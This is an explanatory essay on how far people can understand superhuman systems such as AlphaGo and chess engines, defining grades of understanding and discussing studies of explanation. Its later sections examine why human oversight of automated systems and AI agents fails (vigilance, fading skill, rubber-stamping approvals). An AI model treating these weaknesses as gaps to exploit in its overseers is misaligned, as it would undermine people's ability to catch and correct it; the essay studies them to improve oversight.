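# Understanding superhuman AI well enough to correct it, or only well enough to admire it

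## What does it mean to understand a system that is better than you?

Computer programs now outperform the best people at several tasks, including chess and Go. People can study what such a program produces and come to understand it, but "understand" covers several abilities, and a person may have one without the others. The best-known example is a single move in a game of Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, and won four. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one. Go players call this a shoulder hit and normally play it closer to the edge. A shoulder hit on the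 fifth line lets the opponent build territory along the fourth, and professionals at the time thought that was too much to give away in exchange for influence over the centre.

When AlphaGo played its shoulder hit against Lee, experts first thought something had gone wrong. One match commentator checked his screens for a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. By the next day, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, had told the American Go E-Journal that the move surprised him and that AlphaGo had played "an exquisite game". *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (Kierulf, 2016) argued on the day of the game that the shoulder hit made some odd-looking earlier moves work, and noted that AlphaGo even ended up with ten points of territory there. Lee later called the move "creative and beautiful", Gigaom reports. Opinion had shifted in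 the same way in chess ten years before. Commentators ridiculed a rook manoeuvre that the program Deep Fritz played against the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, until it turned out to have prepared the decisive attack, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019).

After the match Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from a part of AlphaGo that DeepMind had trained to predict human experts' moves, so it measures how unusual the move was for a human, not how good it was.

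Early admirers of AlphaGo's move 37 were right that it was good, but some of them probably overstated how much it mattered. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, called it the critical move that helped AlphaGo win the game. Newer and stronger engines (programs that play chess or Go) don't support this. David Wu, the main developer of the engine KataGo, discussed the position in the comments under *What was so great about Move 37*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the engines' analysis, the balance of the game hardly changes through that move and the next few, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves about as good. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move.

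After the game, these admirers could say why the move worked, but it is much less clear that they could have found the next one like it. Wu doubts that the reason for the choice can practically be put into words, because it depends on a feel for which positions will turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves. Wu thinks that if professionals have that feel today, they got it mostly from practice and feedback. Professionals did start to copy other AlphaGo moves, and *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) shows two official games in which they tried its opening ideas. But copying can work without any grasp of causes, as *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) points out. In this case, Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) described professionals adopting moves although nobody fully understood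 how some of them led to victory.

The fifth game is more telling than the second. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and later wrote a commentary on its games with Lee. At move 40, AlphaGo made a jump towards the centre that none of the experts had imagined, but Fan writes in *Challenge Match* that they all agreed it was right once they had seen it. Eighteen moves later, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. To find out whether this was a blunder like the one that had lost AlphaGo the fourth game, Fan looked up the program's estimate of its winning chances. The estimate had barely moved, so he concluded that AlphaGo had not blundered as it had before. This is an awkward way to check, because if AlphaGo had misjudged the position, its estimate would have been wrong as well.

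### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman at a task when it reliably outperforms the best people at that task. Calling a system superhuman requires naming the task, because the system may be worse than people at other tasks. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go but could not play chess.

Even within one game, whether a human can beat a machine may depend on the handicap. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's leading Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *Go Lives*, still counts KataGo as "100% superhuman", with good reason. Nobody expects a human to win without a handicap, and another engine, FineArt, wins roughly nine in ten casual games against professionals who get the same head start.

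A player can be superhuman at the whole game without being superhuman at every part of it. Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of several promising positions was best. Wu likewise says that top professionals occasionally out-calculate the best engines in sharp fights, but that no human beats them by better judgement over the course of a game. Superhuman players also make mistakes. The thesis *Analyzing KataGo* tested the engine against an exact solver, a program that always computes the right answer, on endgame positions simple enough to solve, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches. A person might hope to catch a stronger player out through failures of this kind.

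Players of chess and Go usually express strength as an Elo rating, which bears the name of the physicist Arpad Elo. After each game a player's rating rises if the result was better than expected and falls if it was worse, and the expectation depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

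Under the Elo formula, a player's expected share of the score is one half when both players have equal ratings. It rises to 64% with a 100-point rating advantage, 76% with 200 points, and 91% with 400. The formula can also be used to estimate the rating gap from results. A system can be stronger than every human and still be much weaker than another system. Gobet and Sala note that the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie, then the world's number one, 3–0 in 2017 lost 89–11 a few months later to its successor, AlphaGo Zero. That score corresponds to a gap of about 363 rating points.

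An Elo rating averages an engine's results over the opponents and positions it happened to face, so an engine can have a very high rating and still mishandle some type of position every time, as long as its opponents rarely steer the game towards it. We also can't tell from a rating whether anyone understands how the engine wins.

### How an engine chooses a move

AlphaGo's method, which KataGo and many other engines have adopted, consists of a policy, a value and a search (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*).

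The policy is a neural network, a program with a very large number of settings that are tuned by training on examples. It takes in the board and returns a probability for every legal move. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on 30 million moves from games between human experts until they could predict the human move 57% of the time. It then improved the networks by having them play thousands of games against each other. The policy reduces the number of moves the program has to consider.

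A value network also takes in the board but returns a single number, which Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes as the predicted probability that the position leads to a win.

The search then looks ahead. Starting from the position on the board, the program plays out a line of imagined moves, and at each step it picks the move with the highest score on

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

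Here Q is the average estimate from earlier lines through this move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of lines that have passed through the position so far, n is the number of those that took this move, and c is a constant that the designers set. When a line reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, the program estimates who is winning there, includes the estimate in the average for every move in the line, and starts another line. After many thousands of lines, it plays the move that they took most often.

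The first term of the formula favours moves that have done well so far. The second gives a bonus to moves that the policy rates highly and to moves that the search has hardly tried. With a P of 1 in 10,000 the bonus is tiny, so the search rarely tries a move like move 37 at first. But if the few lines that include it lead to good estimates, Q rises and the search tries it more often. This fits what Redmond heard from the DeepMind team, that the move was at the edge of the search until analysis of its variations moved it to first place. Newer networks depend less on search to find the move. Wu reports that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a P of about 25% before any search, 2,500 times the probability AlphaGo gave to a human playing it.

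This procedure doesn't give reasons for its moves. An observer can read the probabilities, the estimates and the lines that the search examined, but each estimate is only a number, and the settings that produced it don't translate into anything a Go teacher would say. AlphaGo's goal also makes its moves harder to understand. It maximised the probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a near-certain win by a point and a half over a likely win by twenty. A move that gives away points can be correct by that standard and look careless to a professional. According to Hassabis in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), AlphaGo's estimate indicated a win from about halfway through the second game, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

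### Four grades of understanding

Four abilities are in play in these stories.

- **Appreciation** is seeing why a result is good after someone has shown and explained it.
- **Reproduction** is producing results of the same kind and quality in new cases, without the system.
- **Prediction** is saying what the system will choose in a case not yet seen.
- **Error-spotting** is telling which of the system's outputs are wrong before the consequences show it.

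The experts in Seoul plainly had the first ability with respect to move 37 and to move 40 of the fifth game. They lacked the third on both occasions, and at move 58 Fan needed the program's help with the fourth. Reproduction is easy to confuse with recall, which is repeating a memorised answer. In the second game of the 2026 match, Shin played a long and treacherous corner sequence without a mistake, according to Morse because Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo. That helped in that corner but would not have helped in a position Shin had never studied. Having one of the four grades of ability also doesn't imply having the earlier ones. Someone could learn to guess an engine's next move from long experience of its play without knowing whether the move is good, so each grade needs its own test.

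The grades matter because people want to do more than watch powerful systems. Oversight is the ongoing arrangement that lets people watch a system and correct it. Correction means noticing an error, deciding to act, and replacing the error with something better in time. Suppose the commentators in Seoul could have vetoed AlphaGo's moves. Judging by their first reaction, they would have vetoed move 37. That would have been a false alarm, meaning an overseer's judgement that a correct output is wrong. They would then have had to find another move at least as good before time ran out. Their later admiration would have come too late to help, and it was for a move that needed no correction.

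This raises the questions of which grade of understanding correction needs and which grade people have demonstrably reached with systems better than themselves. Answering the first mostly requires working out what an overseer has to do. Only evidence can settle the second, and the answer may differ between a board game, a mathematical proof and a laboratory experiment.

If the two answers turn out to be different grades of understanding, the gap will be easy to overlook. A person who can explain a system's successes sounds like an expert on it, and both that person and the people who rely on the explanations may assume that the expert would also catch its failures. Something like this happened in Seoul. After Lee won the fourth game, the Korean commentator Song Taegon said that Lee could now read AlphaGo better and better understood how it moved, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate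 challenge* (2016). In Fan's account of the fifth game, Lee looked as if he sensed another sudden reversal after the dead stones at move 58, but ten moves later AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances had climbed above 70%. At move 79 Lee played safe in a position where Fan thinks he would have fought nine times out of ten. Fan attributes this mainly to the sense of superiority that the unexpected gains had given Lee. Lee perhaps regretted that move more than any other in the match.

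## How can the grades of understanding be told apart and tested?

When Song Taegon said that Lee Sedol could now read AlphaGo better, nobody had a way to check the claim. Lee might have become better at predicting AlphaGo's next move or at noticing its bad moves, or he might only have got used to its style. Telling these possibilities apart requires tests that a person can fail. If the grades of understanding are separate abilities, some people should pass the test for one grade and fail the test for another.

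### One chess position, four tests

A chess ending with four pieces is enough to show all the tests. Each square has a letter, from a to h starting at White's left, and a number, from 1 to 8 starting at White's side. White has a king on c2 and a pawn on c7, one step from the far edge. Black has a king in the corner, on a1, and a rook on d4. It is White's turn. A pawn that reaches the far edge turns into a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and players nearly always choose the queen, the strongest piece.

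Here, promoting to a queen throws away the win. Black moves the rook to c4 with check, and White has nothing better than to take it with the queen. Black then has no legal move but isn't in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. If White promotes to a rook instead, the trick fails because a rook on c4 doesn't guard a2, and Black's king can move there. White also threatens mate along the a-file, and Black soon loses the rook or the game. This is the finish of the Saavedra position, named after Fernando Saavedra, a priest who in 1895 found the rook promotion in an ending that a newspaper columnist had published as a draw. Computers have since solved every ending with so few pieces, so the right answer doesn't depend on any engine's estimate.

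To test **appreciation**, an examiner shows a pupil the rook promotion, explains it, and asks what would have gone wrong with a queen. Agreeing with the explanation isn't enough to pass. The examiner can also offer a false explanation, for instance that the rook wins because it gives check, and see whether the pupil notices that the rook doesn't give check.

To test **reproduction**, the examiner takes the engine away and sets new positions, including one that looks much the same but has a different answer. If Black's king is on h1, in the opposite corner, White should promote to a queen, because the stalemate trick no longer works and a new rook would only leave rook against rook, normally a draw. A pupil who has memorised "promote to a rook" gets this wrong, so the test separates reproduction from recall.

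To test **prediction**, the examiner keeps the engine but hides its choice until the pupil has written down a guess. The pupil has to know which winning move this engine will pick, not just find one. In the original position, for example, White can also move the king back to b3 and still win, because Black's best defence leads back to the same position. Ken Regan's slides *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* contain the useful rule that matching a computer's choice means much less when one move is clearly best than when many are nearly equal.

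**Error-spotting** can only be tested with an engine that is sometimes wrong. Suppose programmers saved computing time by letting their engine consider only queens when a pawn promotes. It might still beat every grandmaster, since a queen is rarely the wrong choice, but in this position it would promote to a queen and draw. The pupil passes by objecting before Black's rook reaches c4, but must not object when the engine promotes to a queen with the king on h1. The examiner has to count false alarms as well as misses, because a pupil who objected to every move would catch every error.

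| Grade | Test | A pass in the example | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation | Show a result, explain it, and ask about that case | Says that a queen on c4 leaves Black's king no move | Accepts that the rook wins by giving check |
| Reproduction | Take the system away and set new cases | Takes a rook with the king on a1, a queen with the king on h1 | Takes a rook both times |
| Prediction | Hide the system's choice and ask for it in advance | Names the move that the engine then plays | Names another move, even one that also wins |
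| Error-spotting | Mix right and wrong outputs and ask for a verdict on each before play continues | Objects to the queen only when the king is on a1 | Lets the draw through, or objects both times |

Error-spotting is also the hardest of the four to score. In a full-board position, even the best engines can only estimate how good a move is, and a move they rate slightly lower may lead to the same result. The examiner needs an answer key that doesn't come from the system being tested, and such a key may not exist for a system better than everybody.

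### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers had their own reasons for treating understanding as an ability. Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that understanding why something is so is a kind of intellectual know-how. Someone with this know-how can follow another person's explanation and put it in different words. They can also work from the reason to the conclusion and from the conclusion back to the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

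Appreciation amounts to following an explanation, and handling similar cases comes close to reproduction. Hills's account also explains why telling people the reason is not enough. A pupil whose coach says "take a rook, because of the stalemate" knows the reason on good authority, but may still not know what to do when the king moves to h1. But all of these abilities concern a fact and the reasons for it. They don't include guessing what another player will do or catching that player's mistakes.

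Prediction is closer to philosopher of science Henk de Regt's account of understanding. For de Regt (2015), understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict the phenomenon's behaviour. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Chess players do something similar when they see a lone king in a corner and think of stalemate before calculating any moves.

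By this standard, AlphaGo is only partly intelligible. Anyone can read the formula that steers its search, but that isn't enough to predict that it will play a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Other behavior, such as its tendency to give up points when it was ahead, can be predicted from its goal without calculation.

De Regt requires only that the theory be usable, not that it be true. This is reasonable for physics, where scientists gain real understanding from idealised models, but it is risky with an engine. Someone might predict its ordinary moves quite well from a story about its "style" that has nothing to do with how it works, and the story would probably fail in unusual positions, where an overseer most needs it.

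### Does the pupil improve?

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI research in Britain, proposed three criteria for judging programs that learn, rather than their human pupils. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong one if it also states in symbols what it has learned. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied the same data alone. The comparison with self-study matters because a pupil who sees both examples and explanations might have learned everything from the examples.

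Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues first ran the test thirty years later, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), and modelled it on the comprehension exercises that schoolchildren do. They define a rule's comprehensibility to a group of people as the average accuracy with which members can apply it to new, randomly chosen cases, after studying it briefly and then losing sight of it. One sample item defines a relation, p, in terms of another, p1, which holds between a parent and a child. John is Mary's father, Mary is Harry's mother, and the reader has to work out whether p holds between John and Harry. It does, because p means "grandparent", though you couldn't tell that from the name. Meaningless names like this and the rules' complexity both affected how well people understood the rules.

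In the main experiment, participants failed to learn a concept about relations from a set of examples, but they could apply it correctly once they received the definition that a program called Metagol had learned. The test measured what people could do with the explanation rather than their opinion of it. This was a favourable case because everything Metagol had learned fit in a definition short enough for brief study, and no one has condensed a Go engine's judgement in that way.

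Later work writes the measure as a difference,

E = τ_ex − τ_h,

where τ_ex is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanations and τ_h the average score of people who studied the examples alone. E can be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments on simple two-person games in which explanations helped people when they were simple enough to take in. When they were too complex, people did worse than those who had learned without help.

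The most recent trial, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), found no significant benefit from explanations. Participants tried to learn how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test rules out about half of the possible faults whatever its result, and participants scored points according to how much uncertainty their chosen test would remove. The trial also measured whether the skill carried over to two problems with the same structure, finding blockages in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 taught themselves, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the problems.

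Before the trial, three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated the AI-written explanations above the hand-made templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. Their ratings therefore did not predict what people would learn. Among the 56 participants who had started well, the short expert explanations clearly beat both self-study and the AI-written explanations on the circuits. This finding is less certain because the team looked for it afterwards and the group was small, but it fits the earlier result about complexity. The language models date from early 2025, so current ones may well teach better. That should be tested with pupils' scores, since judges can rate an explanation highly even if it teaches nobody anything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 survey, makes the related recommendation that Michie's ultra-strong criterion be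 a central objective for AI systems that do research.

Researchers can apply Michie's test to a system stronger than all its pupils by giving the pupils problems before and after a lesson, as a study with chess grandmasters did. The later problems have to differ enough from the lesson, because otherwise a good score may reflect only recall.

### Simulation tests

Tests of prediction grew out of research on explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two kinds in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the model's output for an input and answers a question about a change. In the version researchers now commonly use, they alter the input and the person predicts the new output. In the chess example, a person taking a forward test would see the position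 and predict the engine's move. In a counterfactual test, the person would learn that the engine took a rook, then predict its move with Black's king moved to h1.

A person might pass either test without help from the explanation, so the examiner needs a baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor answer first without the explanation and then with it, and counts only the improvement in the explanation's favour.

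Marking can still be awkward, because people disagree about what an explanation implies. For example, a language model might explain that it decided whether one animal can outlive another by comparing their lifespans. Some annotators thought an explanation like this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", but others objected that it didn't give the lifespan of either animal. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore asks people whether the explanation logically entails an answer to each question, drops the questions where it doesn't, and reports how often the inferred answer matches the model's actual answer on the rest. This makes marking more consistent, but an explanation can score well even if it entails answers to very few questions.

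Replacing the human predictors with language models would make such tests much cheaper. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can predict correctly without using the explanation, in which case a good score doesn't measure how much the explanation helped.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) provides the most useful result for telling the grades apart. It collected more than 2,100 responses in forward and counterfactual simulation tests. Users also rated the quality of the explanations they saw, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped with counterfactual simulation. A rating is a crude measure of appreciation, since people can like an explanation they haven't followed. People rely on the same measure whenever they feel that an explanation has made things clear. Results on the two simulation tests did not always match. One explanation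 method improved both kinds of prediction for data in tables, but no method definitely improved both for text.

### Can anyone predict a stronger player?

All these tests assume that a person can predict what the system will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that this is mostly impossible when the system is better than the person. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make the same moves and play at least as well as it does. You don't play that well, so you can't know its moves. Whoever builds a superhuman chess program therefore gives up the ability to foresee its exact moves without a machine's help.

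You can still predict the result even when you can't predict each action. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't say which way the car will turn at any junction, but you can be confident that it will reach the airport, because you know where your friend wants to go and that your friend can drive there. In the same way, to believe that Kasparov is the better chess player is to expect him to win.

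A reader on Arbital objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program by hand. That is true in principle, but it would take impossibly long, and the person would be running the program rather than foreseeing what it does. Yudkowsky also says the argument applies only where perfect play is out of reach. In the four-piece ending, a person who knows the best move can't be outplayed and might well predict the engine every time.

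The argument is only about predicting *every* move, so it rules out less than it seems to. A person who predicted nine moves in ten would foresee a whole 40-move game only about 1.5% of the time (0.9^40 ≈ 0.015). If they played their predictions, they would do almost as well as the engine as long as their wrong guesses were all nearly as good as the engine's moves, but they would lose if one wrong guess per game was a blunder.

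Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes a similar point with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Before each move, you say how likely you think each of Deep Blue's options is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You therefore assign the same probabilities to both players' moves. But when Deep Blue plays something you thought unlikely, you should fear that it has seen something you missed, and when RandomBlue does, you should expect to win sooner. Your probabilities can be well calibrated and still be useless as a guide to strong play. Surprise alone is therefore a poor sign of a mistake, and the commentators who looked for one in AlphaGo's move 37 were reacting as if RandomBlue had played it.

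The argument also leaves room for a weak player to predict a stronger player's mistakes, because copying them, unlike copying good moves, would not make the weak player stronger. Predicting mistakes matters more for oversight. Someone who knows that an engine considers only queen promotions can predict which kind of position it will get wrong, even if they can't guess its moves in ordinary play. People have used this kind of knowledge in real games to beat strong Go programs with an attack they had learned.

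### Do the grades form a ladder?

Passing a harder test of understanding doesn't guarantee passing the easier ones. Yudkowsky's argument does show that a person who could predict the engine's every move could also play at its level. But that person would reproduce the engine's mistakes too, and might not recognise any of them. Nor does playing at the engine's level mean being able to predict its moves, since two equally strong players often choose different good moves.

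The chess ending shows several more ways in which the grades don't form a ladder. To see that choosing a queen is a mistake, a pupil needs to find one reply, the rook to c4. The pupil may still not think of choosing a rook, which is error-spotting without reproduction. The pupil may also have no idea whether the engine will make the mistake, which is error-spotting without prediction. Someone who knows that the engine always chooses a queen will predict this move correctly, perhaps without knowing that it is wrong.

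*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best experimental evidence that the ability to predict a model's output doesn't always come with the ability to spot its errors. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, most of them with the help of a statistical model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Half of those who had a model could see these numbers, and the other half saw only the final price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment. On ordinary apartments, people with a model would have been more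 accurate if they had copied its price.

After ten practice apartments, each participant worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see inside the two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately than everyone else (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). But the model that showed all eight features and their numbers was the hardest to predict, probably because there was too much to take in.

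The last two apartments were chosen so that the model would overprice them. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above the same apartment with one. Users who noticed this should have guessed well below the model's price. For that apartment, users who could see the model's numbers stayed closer to its price than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation judging by the test statistic. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's price, but those who could see its numbers ended up further from the actual sale price. People who had worked without any model did better than either group.

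A second experiment, with 750 new participants and apartment prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the open model disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned at about a third of a standard deviation, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

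Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the model's visible numbers drew attention away from the odd apartment. They also suggest that in the first two experiments, people who could see the numbers corrected the model less well partly because they predicted it better. These people guessed its inflated price fairly well and then had that price in mind when they made their own estimate. People who couldn't see the numbers seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed its price too low, and this mistake may have pulled their own estimate towards a sensible price.

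The participants were members of the public and the model was very simple, so the result may not apply to experts who work with the same system every day. Independent repeats of the experiment are hard to find, and related studies have mixed results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help in marking arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. Transparent help beat opaque help by 18% on a score that penalises both missed events and false ones, and by about 30% when people used it for quality control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), the main analysis showed no significant difference in accuracy between users of open and closed models (p = 0.09), though a follow-up test favoured the open one.

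*Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) reports on a system that turns questions into database queries. The most detailed explanations helped users with hard questions but not with the hardest. One participant who saw moderately detailed explanations described the AI as "often wrong but still convincing". Openness probably helps most when people have already looked at the case for themselves, as in the third apartment experiment, and when they have the time and skill to use what they see.

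An explanation that suits one purpose may not suit another. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared kinds of explanation on simulated users. The users were best at detecting whether a model relied on a feature it was not supposed to use, a form of error-spotting, when the explanations matched the model's workings most faithfully. They were best at predicting the model's output under time pressure when the explanations mentioned only a few features.

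In the apartment experiments, seeing inside the model did help the researchers find its errors. They needed apartments that the model would get badly wrong, and they chose them by looking at how much it added for each bathroom.

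## Which grade does correction require?

The participants in the apartment experiments could correct the model by writing down a different price. They had no deadline, and no sale depended on their answer. Correcting a system that does real work involves more, and some parts of that job require more understanding than others.

### The parts of a correction

Suppose a human overseer can veto the moves of the imaginary chess engine that considers only queens when a pawn promotes. In the ending with Black's king on a1, the engine proposes a queen. The overseer first has to notice that Black's rook can go to c4 and force a stalemate. Then the overseer has to decide whether to veto the move, which isn't easy because the engine beats every grandmaster and the overseer probably doesn't.

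The overseer also has to choose a better move, because a correct objection can still lead to a worse result. Suppose the overseer rejects promotion to a queen and promotes to a bishop instead. Black's rook goes to c4 as before, but now it attacks both the king and the bishop. Black wins the bishop and then the game, so the overseer has turned a draw into a loss.

All this has to happen before White's time runs out. In this position the overseer can gain a little time by moving the king to b3, since Black's best defense merely repeats the position. But Black can claim a draw if the position occurs a third time. Few systems outside chess let an overseer wait so easily.

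Finding the fault is a separate job, and it matters most to someone who wants to prevent a repeat. The engine chose a queen because its programmers left out the other pieces, but an overseer who sees only the move might blame a bad estimate of the position. Sometimes nobody can find the fault even after the damage is obvious. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), gives an example in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Each of a company's 100 workers makes one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails at launch, a worker can't tell, even in hindsight, whether the part they made was to blame.

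### Four kinds of correction

Not every correction includes all five parts. To stop or reverse a decision, an overseer needs to know that it is wrong, but not why or what would have been right. This requires only the error-spotting grade.

If an AI's decisions are easy to reverse, people may not even need to recognise a bad one before they see its consequences. A shop that lets a program set its prices can see what sells and change the prices back the next day. This works only if the consequences are visible, though. When a bank's program wrongly refuses a loan, the bank never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it.

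Stopping a system isn't always easy either. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft in flight is different because somebody has to stabilise it. A pilot who switches off a faulty autopilot must then fly the plane, so stopping this system requires reproduction after all.

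An overseer may also choose among options that the system offers. If the engine lists a queen, a rook and a king move, the overseer has to tell which are wrong but doesn't have to come up with the rook move. This is still error-spotting, but the overseer must also rank the remaining options. Appreciation is a poor substitute because it starts from a result that is good, and a system can explain a bad option persuasively too. Choosing also fails if every option is bad. An overseer who can try one option and switch later doesn't need to judge as well at the start.

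Repairing one output takes error-spotting and some reproduction. The overseer has to produce something better than the system's choice, but only when the system went wrong. This can be easy. A superhuman engine's blunder may be so bad that any club player could improve on it, even though the same player couldn't match the engine's ordinary moves. The task becomes much harder if the overseer is mistaken and the output was fine, as would have happened if someone had vetoed AlphaGo's move 37.

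To repair the system itself, someone has to predict which other cases it will get wrong, but not the rest of its behavior. Repairing the system may take less skill at the task than repairing a single output. A programmer who barely knows the rules of chess could fix every position of this type at once by telling the queen-only engine to consider all four pieces. The programmer would still need someone to check that the new version hadn't started to make other mistakes, and should keep the old version in case it had.

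This repair is easy because the fault is in a line of code that people wrote. When a system has learned its behaviour from examples, repair may also require knowledge of its inner workings that none of the four grades includes. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) argues that every sophisticated system eventually fails in some way its designers didn't foresee, and that a country then needs people who can trace the failure to first principles. Its best example is a small neural network that researchers trained to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers return to zero after reaching a limit. The researchers worked out that the network turned addition into rotation around a circle, but only because they already knew the mathematics of Fourier analysis and recognised it inside the network. The essay argues for American mathematics funding, and one toy network doesn't show that the same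 approach would work on a system many orders of magnitude larger. But the example does suggest that long experience of the network's outputs would not have been enough to reveal how it worked.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

All four kinds of correction involve spotting errors, and Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave a strong reason to doubt that people can do it. She concluded that the person monitoring an automated system "has been given an impossible task". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator. If the machine follows fully specified rules, it applies them faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so no one can check in real time that it is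 following them correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which to accept.

The argument is strongest when operators can judge a decision only by their own opinion of it, but often there is another standard. An operator who could never have chosen the right valve settings can still see that a tank is overheating. Someone who is worse than a machine on average may also be better in the cases it gets wrong. So the task isn't always impossible, but Bainbridge also describes several reasons why people do it badly.

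One problem is attention. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Skills also fade without practice. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may have become inexperienced at running it, and takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. The operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process as well as skill, and someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have one. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift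 to get a feel for what the process was doing.

How much this matters depends on the time available. Manual shutdown is reasonable if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what has happened. If failure takes only seconds, Bainbridge says, the response must be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

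Bainbridge's remedies have drawbacks too. Operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. If operators must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if other methods would work better. This requirement would probably have ruled out AlphaGo's move 37 in 2016. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a control system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late.

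Barry Strauch, in a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that went on to cause accidents, and in his subtitle he describes the ironies as still unresolved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the same argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues think oversight wears down the abilities it depends on. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, many of them short or based on users' self-reports, so how quickly those abilities decline remains uncertain.

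### When does it pay to overrule a better system?

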